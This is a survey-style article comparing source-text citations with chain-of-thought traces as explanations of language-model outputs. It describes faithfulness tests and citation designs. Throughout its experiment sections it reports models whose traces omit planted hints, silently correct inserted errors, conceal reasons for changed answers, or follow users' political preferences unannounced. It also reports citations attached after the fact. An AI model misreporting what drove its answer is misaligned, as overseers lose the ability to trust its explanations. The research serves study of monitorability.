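# Linking AI outputs to source text as an alternative to chain-of-thought explanations

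## What a link to source text claims and how it differs from a reasoning trace

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search engines, answer questions, summarize records and sort documents for people who may need to check the results. A model can support an output by linking it to source text, either by quoting a passage or by adding a marker that points to one. It can also write out its steps towards the answer as free-form text, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Research on links has grown quickly. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on the subject, 96 of them from 2024.

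*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates the difference with an invented case of content moderation. Someone posts a comment about "great barbecue from a new restaurant", with a mild swear word before "great" for emphasis, and a model wrongly decides to remove it. The model's free-text reason is that the comment uses the word and that the word is a personal attack. A reasoning trace reaches the same decision in more steps: the comment contains the word, the word is a personal attack, the platform forbids personal attacks, so the comment must go. Both read well, and a moderator who sees only the reason can't tell that it is wrong. In a third version, the model quotes the sentence from the comment as its evidence, so the moderator can see the mistake at a glance and overturn the decision.

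The quotation works because it is long enough. If the model had quoted only the swear word, the moderator would have learned no more from it than from the free-text reason.

Elbakian and Carton call free-text reasons and reasoning traces abstractive, because they restate the input in new words, and call quoted evidence extractive. An extractive rationale is a subset of the input text that a model offers as the reason for its prediction, and each marked stretch of text in it is a span. A prompted explanation of either kind is more text that the model generates alongside its decision, and the two need not share a cause. Elbakian and Carton therefore do not treat a quotation as showing how the model works. They tested whether correct explanations accompany correct decisions in GPT-4 and Gemini, a property they call external faithfulness. Internal faithfulness is the match between an explanation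 and the process behind the decision.

### Where an answer comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far, and the system picks one. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and on the prompt, which contains the question and any instructions or documents that the user or the system has added.

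Parametric memory is information a model can state from its weights without reading it in the prompt. Most models can name the capital of Germany this way. The weights contain no document a reader could open, so an answer from parametric memory has no source in the ordinary sense.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called a retriever finds documents relevant to the question, the system copies them into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Developers use RAG to reduce invented facts and to bring in material that is newer or more specialized than the training data. Plain RAG produces an answer without references, as Schreieder and colleagues point out, so developers have to add a mechanism that links statements to documents.

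A model with five passages about Berlin in its prompt can still write "Berlin" because training made that word likely. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore treats the idea that a cited document had any causal influence on the statement it accompanies as an unverified assumption. The model may answer from parametric memory and then add a plausible citation.

### What a reasoning trace contains

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the text a model writes before its answer. In it the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail. In the page's sample trace, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace names Euclid's algorithm and runs it in three lines: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, which gives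 21. A reader can check every line by hand, whether or not the model actually got its answer this way.

A sample in *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's equivalent page, is at the other extreme. The model is asked for the capital of France. In the summary of its reasoning, it says the fact is well known, considers mentioning the city's history and art, and decides to keep the reply short. The summary gives the reader nothing to check. A reader can check arithmetic within the trace itself, but a trace about a fact or a document refers to something outside it, and a reader who cannot see what it refers to has to trust the trace.

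Outsiders often do not get the reasoning trace itself. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on its newer models, an empty field. No setting returns the raw text. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary.

### The two claims in a citation

A citation is a marker that ties one statement in an output to a source document or to a span within it. In everyday use it carries two claims at once: the source backs the statement, and the statement came from the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, pull the two apart. Take a statement *s* and the set *A* of documents that the system has retrieved into the prompt. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if

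- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, regardless of what produced the statement. Correctness is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. These terms can confuse newcomers because other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between an answer and its documents, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness.

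Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system has retrieved two documents: document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin". If it drew the answer from document 1 and cites document 1, the citation is faithful. If it answered from parametric memory and then cited document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. If it answered from memory and then cited document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is both post-rationalized and wrong. A reader who opens document 2 will catch the wrong citation. But a reader who opens document 1 can't tell whether the citation is faithful or post-rationalized, because the answer, the citation marker and the document are the same in both cases.

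Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe models that write the answer first and then cite whatever passage looks close enough. The presence of a citation therefore doesn't show whether the answer came from the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested six models. The four largest attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the answers they gave from memory, within a few points of the rate for answers that came from the passages.

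Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, because a model that chooses its citation after the answer will choose one that agrees. This goes too far for settled facts, since document 1 is good evidence that Berlin is the capital of Germany however the model came to cite it. But the argument holds where sources conflict. Suppose a model already favours one treatment and has five clinical studies in its prompt. If it looks for a study that agrees, it will cite that one, and the reader will not hear about the other four. The argument also holds when the question is about the system rather than the fact. A hospital that wants to know whether its software reads the patient's record learns nothing from citations that the software would have attached anyway.

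A link also depends on which words its marker is attached to. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, is in a coma. The answer has markers on "novel" and "the choice" but none on "three months", which is what the user asked for. Evaluators who average over only the citations present would miss this gap. Researchers therefore often split an output into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and check whether each claim has a citation and whether the citation supports it.

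### Sources that support and sources that cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) made a similar distinction a year earlier for attribution in general. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution identifies a source that helped produce it. In the paper's formal scheme, a function *v* scores a stretch *z* of the output paired with a source *s*, and the pair counts as an attribution if *v*(*z*, *s*) reaches a chosen threshold. The choice of *v* determines whether the attribution is corroborative or contributive.

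For corroboration, *v* compares two texts. The criterion may be an exact match, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, which means that *z* follows logically from *s*. People can judge entailment by reading, and researchers also use entailment checks, which are automatic tests of whether one text implies another. The comparison does not involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had written it.

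For contribution, *v* compares the output with what it would have been without the source. Worledge and colleagues define this for training data, where the test is whether retraining the model without a source changes the content of its output. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A source contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would write "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would write "3,475,000 meters", which has the same content. In an appendix, they extend the test to documents in the prompt by asking what the output would have been without the document. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) took up that version under the name context attribution, which means scoring each part of the prompt by its influence on the output.

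Support and influence can occur in any combination, and the capital of Germany supplies examples for most of them.

| | The source influenced the statement | The source did not influence the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the statement** | Faithful: the model takes "Berlin" from document 1 and cites it | Post-rationalized but correct: the model has "Berlin" from memory and cites document 1 |
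| **The source does not support the statement** | Misread: the model draws a false statement from a passage that does not contain it | Post-rationalized and wrong: the model has "Berlin" from memory and cites document 2 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that when a model misinterprets a fact and writes something false, a corroborative method, which searches for supporting text, may return nothing because nothing in the prompt backs the statement. A contributive method would identify the passage the model misread, so somebody could correct the error.

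Some users need both kinds of attribution for the same text. Worledge and colleagues describe a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. Corroborative sources help the lawyer confirm that the contract complies with local law, and they can come from a database outside the model's training data. Contributive sources show whether the wording comes from contracts for another state or country.

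Influence is harder to measure than the table suggests, because a low score can mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that it was redundant. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a prompt that includes software documentation, according to which the command df.append() works in version 1.x of the pandas library. The passage supports the model's answer. But if the model's weights hold the same fact, deleting the passage changes nothing, and a method that scores passages by deletion may score its influence near zero. Trinh and colleagues distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries. The two are the same only when the passage is the only source of that knowledge. The same problem arises when two passages have the same content, since deleting either one leaves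 the other in place.

### When the system makes the link

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-hoc citation. The model may answer without documents, or it may read retrieved documents and write an answer without citation markers. A search independent of any earlier retrieval then supplies the citations. Wallat and colleagues call such links "unfaithful to the model by design". The search looks for text that matches the finished statement, so its result depends on that statement and the document collection, not on what happened while the model was writing. It may return a passage the model read, but it would return the same passage if the model had never seen it.

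Saxena and colleagues nevertheless recommend post-hoc citation as the first choice for high-stakes work. They compared it with generation-time citation, in which the model writes text and citation markers together. On ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, their advanced post-hoc method covered 75% of the reference citations and scored 42% for correctness, while the advanced generation-time method covered 37% and scored 21%. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, generation-time citation scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27%, while post-hoc citation scored 75% and covered 74%. Both measures compare the citations with a reference list. Human evaluators also judged whether the evidence backed each claim and whether each cited source existed. The study did not measure whether a source had influenced an answer. The recommendation may well suit a reader who wants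 to check an answer against a source, but it does not address what the model based the answer on.

In generation-time citation, the documents are in the prompt when the model writes the statement, so they could have shaped it. But the model generates the citation marker in the same way as every other token. Wallat and colleagues therefore class such a citation as a self-explanation, like chain of thought, and expect similar doubts to apply. In their experiment on one commercial model, many citations looked post-rationalized.

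A system can also choose the passages before it writes. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, split the work into steps. The model copies out relevant spans from the documents, and the system drops any span that string matching cannot find there. The model then groups the spans into clusters, one for each planned sentence. Finally it writes sentence by sentence, looking for the sentence with the highest probability

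*p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁),

where *s*₁ to *s*ᵢ are the sentences so far and *C*ᵢ₊₁ is the next cluster of spans. Each cluster becomes the citation for its sentence, with no search afterwards. This order gives the link a better title to report the model's basis than the other two do. It still falls short of proof, because the weights take part in every sentence and the marked spans sit inside documents that the model can also read.

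The method of Slobodkin and colleagues also gives readers less text to check. In their tests on long-form question answering, the cited text came to about 65 tokens per sentence, compared with about 2,150 for a baseline that cited whole sources. Such precise citations are unusual. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the studies cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs, 12% cited sentences and 2% cited tokens.

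### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor, in the broad sense, is anyone outside the system who has to decide whether to rely on its output, such as a moderator reviewing removals or a doctor reading a machine-written summary. An auditor may ask whether the source supports the output, what produced the output, what would have changed it, and whether someone else can repeat the check. Reasoning traces and links to source text address different questions from this list.

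A link is well suited to checking support because it gives the reader two texts to compare. A trace can be used to check support only where its steps contain their own evidence, as in the greatest common divisor example. In the barbecue example, the trace consists of a rule and a finding about the comment, and the finding is false.

A reasoning trace offers more information than a link about what produced the output. It takes the form of an account of the steps to the answer, including steps that involve no document, such as applying a rule. A link only implies that a passage contributed to the output, without showing how the model interpreted it. The quoted barbecue sentence shows that the removal was a mistake but does not explain why the model made it. The free-text reason, if accurate, shows that the model mistook a word of emphasis for an insult.

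Neither form states what would have changed the output, but both have testable implications. The moderation trace implies that the comment would have stayed up without the swear word. For citations, Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If the relevant information in the cited document is altered, the model should either write a different statement or base the same statement on something else. If irrelevant documents are added and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. The first test allows for an answer that doesn't change when its source is removed, since a model without document 1 may still write "Berlin" from memory. A passage can therefore have produced an answer that would have been worded the same without it, so an auditor has to ask separately whether the passage produced the answer and whether the answer would have changed without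 it.

Two readers with the same statement and source can each check whether the source supports the statement and compare verdicts, without access to the model. A reasoning trace allows this only where its steps can be checked on their own, and for the commercial models described above, outsiders see at most a summary of the trace. A reader with a single finished answer cannot check whether the source influenced the statement, which is the causal half of a citation. That requires running the system again with the document altered or removed, or examining the network while it writes. Wallat and colleagues conjecture that any evaluation of faithfulness needs both the citations and the process that generated them.

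## Experiments on whether reasoning traces report what drove the answer

Finding out whether a reasoning trace led to the answer requires more than one run of the model, as it does with a citation. Researchers change one thing between runs. Some add a hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions it. Others edit the trace and check whether the answer changes. Both groups call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer.

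### Planting a hint

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model calculates the hypotenuse as √(25 + 144) = 13 and adds the three sides to get 30. The experimenter then asks again, adding to the prompt the false statement that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. Suppose the model now answers 32. The added statement very probably caused the change, because the prompts are otherwise identical. If the new trace repeats the earlier steps and ends in 32 without mentioning the statement, it omits the cause of the answer.

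Over many questions, the score is the share of changed answers whose traces mention the hint. Unchanged answers don't count, because a trace doesn't need to mention a hint that had no effect, so a model that ignores every hint can't be scored.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team ordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on questions where it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the traces never mentioned the order. In 2025, Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on newer models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

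Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated Anthropic's study with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low early figures do not hold for all models. The rates also depend on how the traces are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

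The hints in these studies sat in the user's question, but in a system that retrieves documents, much of what shapes an answer comes from those documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 5,000 prompts that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an email or a web page reaches a model that works as an agent. For answers that followed the preference, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to follow it. On all 15 models, traces recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

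Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how each source had shaped the answer. They measured how often answers followed a preference without the trace recording the decision to do so, and compared this rate between the two routes. The test is strict because a trace fails if it mentions the preference but includes no intention to act on it. The instruction narrowed the gap between the routes on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because influence from the user's message went unrecorded more often. Asking for sources in a trace therefore does not reliably produce a list of the sources that affected the answer.

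### Cutting, corrupting or replacing a step

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning traces of Claude models short, added mistakes to them or paraphrased them, and then checked whether the answer changed. If an answer stays the same after earlier steps are removed or made false, it did not depend on those steps. How much the answers depended on the traces varied widely between tasks.

In one case from *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), an agent built on GPT-4o answered a question about global warming and wrote out its steps. The experimenter replaced the first step with one that denied human-caused climate change, and the agent wrote the remaining steps and a new answer from there. The new answer scored 0.97 for similarity to the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers persisted after such reversals in 96% of science cases but only 20% of mathematics cases. These figures come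 from 30 traces of one older model, so they are weak evidence.

Khanzadeh concludes that the trace is a justification added after the fact, but also notes that the agent often identifies the contradiction in its next steps and returns to its usual answer. If the agent points out a false premise and then drops it, the trace has recorded what happened. An unchanged answer is therefore not enough to show that a trace misreports the reasoning, and the experimenter also has to look at how the new steps connect.

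Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built that requirement into a benchmark. Let *o* be the model's ordinary output, consisting of a trace, an optional explanation and an answer. The experimenter writes a piece of flawed reasoning that argues for a different answer and places it at the start of the model's trace. The model continues from there and produces a second output, *o*′. The pair counts as faithful if

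χ(*o*) = 1, χ(*o*′) = 1 and κ(*o*, *o*′) = 1.

Here χ is 1 if each part of an output either supports the same answer as the text before it or identifies what was wrong with that text. κ is 1 if the inserted reasoning changes the answer that the trace supports or the answer the model gives.

In the triangle example, the inserted reasoning might conclude that the perimeter is 32. A model that then answers 32 passes, although the answer is wrong. A model that answers 30 without comment fails, because nothing in the text explains the switch. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. Applied literally, the formula also fails a model that points out the error and then answers 30, which most people would consider the best response. The output is coherent, but the insertion has changed neither the conclusion of the model's reasoning nor its final answer.

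RFEval contains 7,186 problems in seven tasks. Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs was 24% for writing code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. By model, it ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness, from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards a correct answer in the right format but not a trace that leads to it. Once they controlled for model and task, accuracy did not predict faithfulness.

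Most of the failures behind the 49.7% figure occurred after the experimenter inserted foreign text, and incoherence was comparatively rare in undisturbed outputs, so the figure does not estimate how many everyday traces are unfaithful. The result does show that models often depart from their written reasoning without indicating it. An auditor who followed such a trace line by line would reach a different answer from the model's.

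*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether a thought in the trace can change an answer without the model disclosing it in its own account of that answer. The paper reports that inserted thoughts, such as a decision not to mention Lincoln, reliably changed what models wrote. When the inserted reason was extreme, most models almost never disclosed it. Even Qwen3-235B, which was more forthcoming about plausible reasons, disclosed extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

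### When the answer forms

Inserting text disturbs the process under study. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) left the traces unchanged and tested at which step the answer was already present inside the network. They split each trace into steps and, at each one, passed the network's internal state through its output layer, as if the model had to answer immediately. This gives a probability for the correct answer, and they counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. A step is aligned if the model has committed and the correct answer has appeared in the written text, or if neither has happened yet.

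Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, 61.9% of steps were aligned on average. The figure varied widely by task. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 4% on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, and 90% on a general-knowledge test. In 58% of the 168,302 mismatches, the internal signal had already settled while the model kept writing text that looked like deliberation. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps with text from elsewhere left accuracy essentially unchanged, which means that much of the original text did not contribute to the answer.

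This finding concerns when the model commits to an answer and doesn't show whether the late steps are true. The probe also tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot detect an early commitment to a wrong one. A probability of 0.3 is a low threshold for commitment, although the results held at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5.

### Telling faithful traces from unfaithful ones

Few auditors can run such probes, so it matters whether they can tell just by reading a trace if it reports what drove the answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on two collections of labelled traces. BonaFide contains 1,016 traces whose answers followed a misleading hint, and 87.5% of them do not acknowledge the hint. FaithCoT-Bench contains 1,304 traces that experts labelled by hand. Two language models judged the traces,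 seeing only the question, the trace and the answer. Averaged over the two collections, one judge had a balanced accuracy of about 50% and the other about 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

Wang and colleagues' detector reached 74% accuracy. It runs the finished trace through a small open-weight model and records the model's internal states at each layer and in each fifth of the trace. It then compares these states with patterns that separated faithful from unfaithful traces in labelled examples. Accuracy was 85% to 88% on BonaFide and 62% to 64% on biomedical questions.

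But other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written the traces. The detector therefore measures how a small model responds to a text and has no access to the computation that produced it. Whatever the detector picks up must be in the text, though the judges missed it. The judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might do better. At 74% accuracy, the detector still gets about one trace in four wrong.

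### The argument against traces as explanations

In 2025, Barez and colleagues concluded from the early experiments that a faithful explanation must meet three conditions: its steps follow valid rules, the conclusion depends on those steps, and the explanation discloses all the relevant causes. A trace fails the third condition when it omits a planted hint that the model used. It fails the first when the model silently corrects an error. For example, a model may write that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then a few lines later add 13 to the other sides instead and reach the right perimeter. Yet of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using traces, but want nobody to accept one as an explanation without further verification.

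They call a step irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the answer. But if an answer has two independent supports, removing either one leaves it unchanged, just as deleting a passage leaves an answer unchanged when the model also has the passage's content in its weights. The global warming answer may have two such supports. A trace can therefore fail this test and still accurately report one of the routes to the answer.

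The best-known reply to the hint studies, made by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, is that these studies tested traces where they are least informative. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Following a planted hint needs no intermediate result, so the model can do it without mentioning the hint in the trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats a task's need for written steps as a condition for relying on traces at all.

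The experiments support only part of this reply. Khanzadeh's contrast between mathematics and science fits it, but in RFEval mathematics and code had the lowest scores, which Han and colleagues attribute to silent corrections. The two results can be reconciled, since a model that recalculates after a planted error may well need its own new steps, but the reader then has to work out which steps the model used. Li and colleagues found that alignment tended to be lowest where written steps raised accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 over 35 pairs of model and benchmark, though the planning puzzles account for much of that. Davies and Bearman also describe traces that a model needs as room for computation even though the words do not describe the computation. Showing that a model needs the text to reach its answer therefore doesn't show that the text means what it appears to mean.

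The reply also applies to fewer tasks as models improve. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much larger set of tasks without written reasoning. For those tasks, the model does not have to write down its intermediate results.

A different reply comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. A model decides, say, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

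(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Over 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ran from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also beat one by a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so plausibility alone does not account for the gain. The main runs used explanations written for the user, but reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

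Some explanations were misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction.

The two papers, which share an author, Noah Siegel, disagree less than their titles suggest. On average, explanations do carry information about a model's behaviour, so they shouldn't be dismissed entirely. But Mayne and colleagues themselves caution that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. Barez and colleagues warn about the situation an auditor is usually in, reviewing a single decision with no way to know whether its explanation is one of the misleading ones.

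### The newest models

Public evidence on the strongest models of 2026 comes mostly from their developers. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They recommend using hint tests to detect reasoning that justifies an answer after the fact, altering steps to detect text that only gives the model room to compute, and paraphrasing to detect content hidden in the wording. None of the three companies reports results for all three kinds of test. Anthropic's internal audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that its traces are less faithful than a previous-generation model's in some scenarios. The companies use different measures, so nobody can rank their models on faithfulness.

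### What a trace can show that a span cannot

Links would also miss part of the solution to the triangle problem. A citation could point to the 5 and 12 in the question, but the numbers 25, 144, 169, 13 and 30 appear only in the trace, where a reader can check each one. Similarly, when an inference combines several premises, links can identify every premise but still leave out the order in which the model combined them and the rule it applied at each step.

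Traces also have an advantage when a model sets a source aside. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source text. In 65% of the traces from a Claude Sonnet model, and 97% of those on safety and social topics, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without any comment in the trace. A link to the source would look the same in both cases, but Claude's trace lets an auditor see the objection and judge whether it was justified. In the earlier example of a model with five clinical studies in its prompt, a trace could likewise state why the model rejected four of them, whereas a citation names only the study it used.

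Some traces in the study by Gema and colleagues recorded a decision to suit the answer to the user's politics. No passage in a source could support or contradict such a statement, because it is about the model's aim. A link to the user's profile would show at most that the profile was relevant. Such a statement can be the most useful sentence in the output, but its absence proves little, since many answers followed the user's preference when the trace stated no intention to do so.

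### Why a trace is hard to falsify

Readers can check a quotation by looking for its words in the source document, but they can't check much of a reasoning trace this way. For example, a trace might include the sentence "The second study is less reliable, so I give it less weight." A reader can look up the study and judge its reliability, but no document records whether the model gave it less weight.

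The outsider could run the system again with a stronger version of the second study, but neither possible result would refute the sentence. If the answer stays the same, other evidence may have been sufficient. If it changes, the study had some influence, but the trace may still have misdescribed how much or why. Researchers therefore test hundreds of cases and report rates, which can support a conclusion about a model but not about the single trace an auditor is checking. If a trace must quote its inputs, the auditor can check the quotes against fixed text, but can't check the rest of the trace this way.

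Researchers often cannot even rerun a model with an edited reasoning trace. Han and colleagues left closed commercial models out of their main results because some of these systems check whether the trace has been edited. When the researchers pasted the flawed reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as text written by the user.

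## What system design can guarantee about quoted text

A developer can design a system to guarantee some properties of its quotations, so that an auditor doesn't have to test for them in every answer. The simplest designs guarantee that the quoted words exist in the source. Stricter designs make the system choose a passage before writing about it, or show only the passage to the model that makes the decision.

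### Exact quotation

A language model that copies a passage token by token can make mistakes. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter question-answering system. GopherCite writes an answer, a document title and a quotation from that document as a single string, with special symbols around each part. After brief training on examples that people had rated as good, the model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. The developers removed the remaining errors with constrained sampling, which allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the retrieved documents once the model has opened a quotation.

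The order of the string matters for what the quotation can show. GopherCite writes from left to right, so the probability of its output splits into two factors:

*P*(answer, quotation | question, documents) = *P*(answer | question, documents) × *P*(quotation | answer, question, documents).

The model writes the answer first and then picks a quotation to go with it, so the design does not require the quoted passage to have shaped the answer. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quotation explains why the model gave that answer.

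GopherCite was trained to give answers that people judge to be supported. Raters compared pairs of answers, and a second model was trained to predict their preferences. GopherCite generates many candidate answers to each question and shows the one with the highest predicted score. People judged its answers both plausible and supported by their quotation for 80% of a filtered set of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least confident, the rates rose to 90% and 80%. Some supported answers were still false, because the model could pick misleading evidence even from an authoritative source.

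Newer systems copy quoted passages from the source instead of asking the model to retype them. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers building on Claude, splits each document into sentences. The model refers to these sentences in a standard format, and the system turns each reference into a location and copies out the text. In the documentation's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The claim about the grass cites characters 0 to 20, and the claim about the sky cites characters 20 to 36. Anyone who has the document can check the quotation against those characters. The programmer Simon Willison likens the feature to Deterministic Quoting, an earlier pattern by Matt Yeung in which software copies the quotation from the source so that the model can't alter it.

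An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". That guarantee covers only the pointers, so a claim may still have no citation. When developers use the feature to extract data from a document, Anthropic advises checking that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither. If a developer asks for only JSON, a common data format, the response may contain few or no citations.

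The feature also can't cite some of the model's input, including images, scanned pages without extractable text, and the "title" and "context" fields. If a hospital's developer puts a patient's allergy in the context field, the model may recommend a drug because of that allergy, but no citation can point to it.

A valid pointer can also mislead. For example, a report on a clinical trial might say, "The first analysis found that the drug halved mortality. The investigators later withdrew that analysis because of a coding error." A model that claims the drug halves mortality can cite the first sentence. The quotation is exact, and on its own it supports the claim. A pointer to the quotation's location helps more than the quotation alone, because a reader who follows it will find the next sentence. But the system doesn't check whether the quotation represents its context fairly or whether the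 quoted sentence influenced the claim.

### Selecting passages before writing

The system designed by Slobodkin and colleagues chooses passages before it writes, so it cannot search for passages to fit a finished sentence. What else the design guarantees depends on what the model receives when it writes.

Slobodkin and colleagues built two versions. The prompted version uses Gemini. Each writing call contains the sentences written so far and the documents, with markers around the spans for the next sentence. The prompt tells the model to cover all the marked text and nothing else, and only that instruction restricts the model to the marked text. The system cuts off each document after its last marked span to save space, but the model can still read everything before that point.

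The other version uses a smaller model trained for each step. According to the paper's appendix, its writing step receives only the spans for the next sentence and the sentences already written, which keeps out unmarked text. On the summarization task, the writing step's input averaged 348 tokens, compared with 17,003 in the prompted version. But material from earlier spans can still reach later sentences through the text already written, and the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

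Unmarked details do get into the output. Human evaluators checked a variant of the prompted version that plans and writes in a single call. In question answering, the cited spans fully supported 94.4% of sentences, compared with 87.6% for a baseline that cited whole documents. In summarization, the spans did worse than whole documents, at 79.9% compared with 89.3%. Of the 109 sentences that lacked full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the span or in the one next to it.

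One of these partly supported sentences is about Obama's campaign finance report, but the cited span mentions only "the president". The name probably came from a nearby sentence, but the model could also have supplied it from its weights, and a reader can't tell which from the citation.

The single-call variant also weakens the guarantee about order. The model drafts a sentence for each group of spans and then revises the drafts into a final text. The system takes the citations from the drafting stage, so the cited spans came before the draft, but the revision may have added other content.

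Another gap arises at the start of the process, because the selecting step receives both the question and all the documents. A model can choose an answer at that point and then mark the passages that agree with it, as in the earlier example of the five clinical studies. Researchers analyzed this problem in detail for a simpler kind of system.

### Giving the predictor only the span

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) split a text classifier into two networks. A selector marks some words in the input, and a predictor assigns a label or rating from those words alone. The marked words are the extractive rationale. Lei and colleagues trained both networks on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and other aspects. For a high appearance rating, the selector should mark a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

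Nobody tells the selector which words are right. The two networks learn together, by minimizing the expected value of

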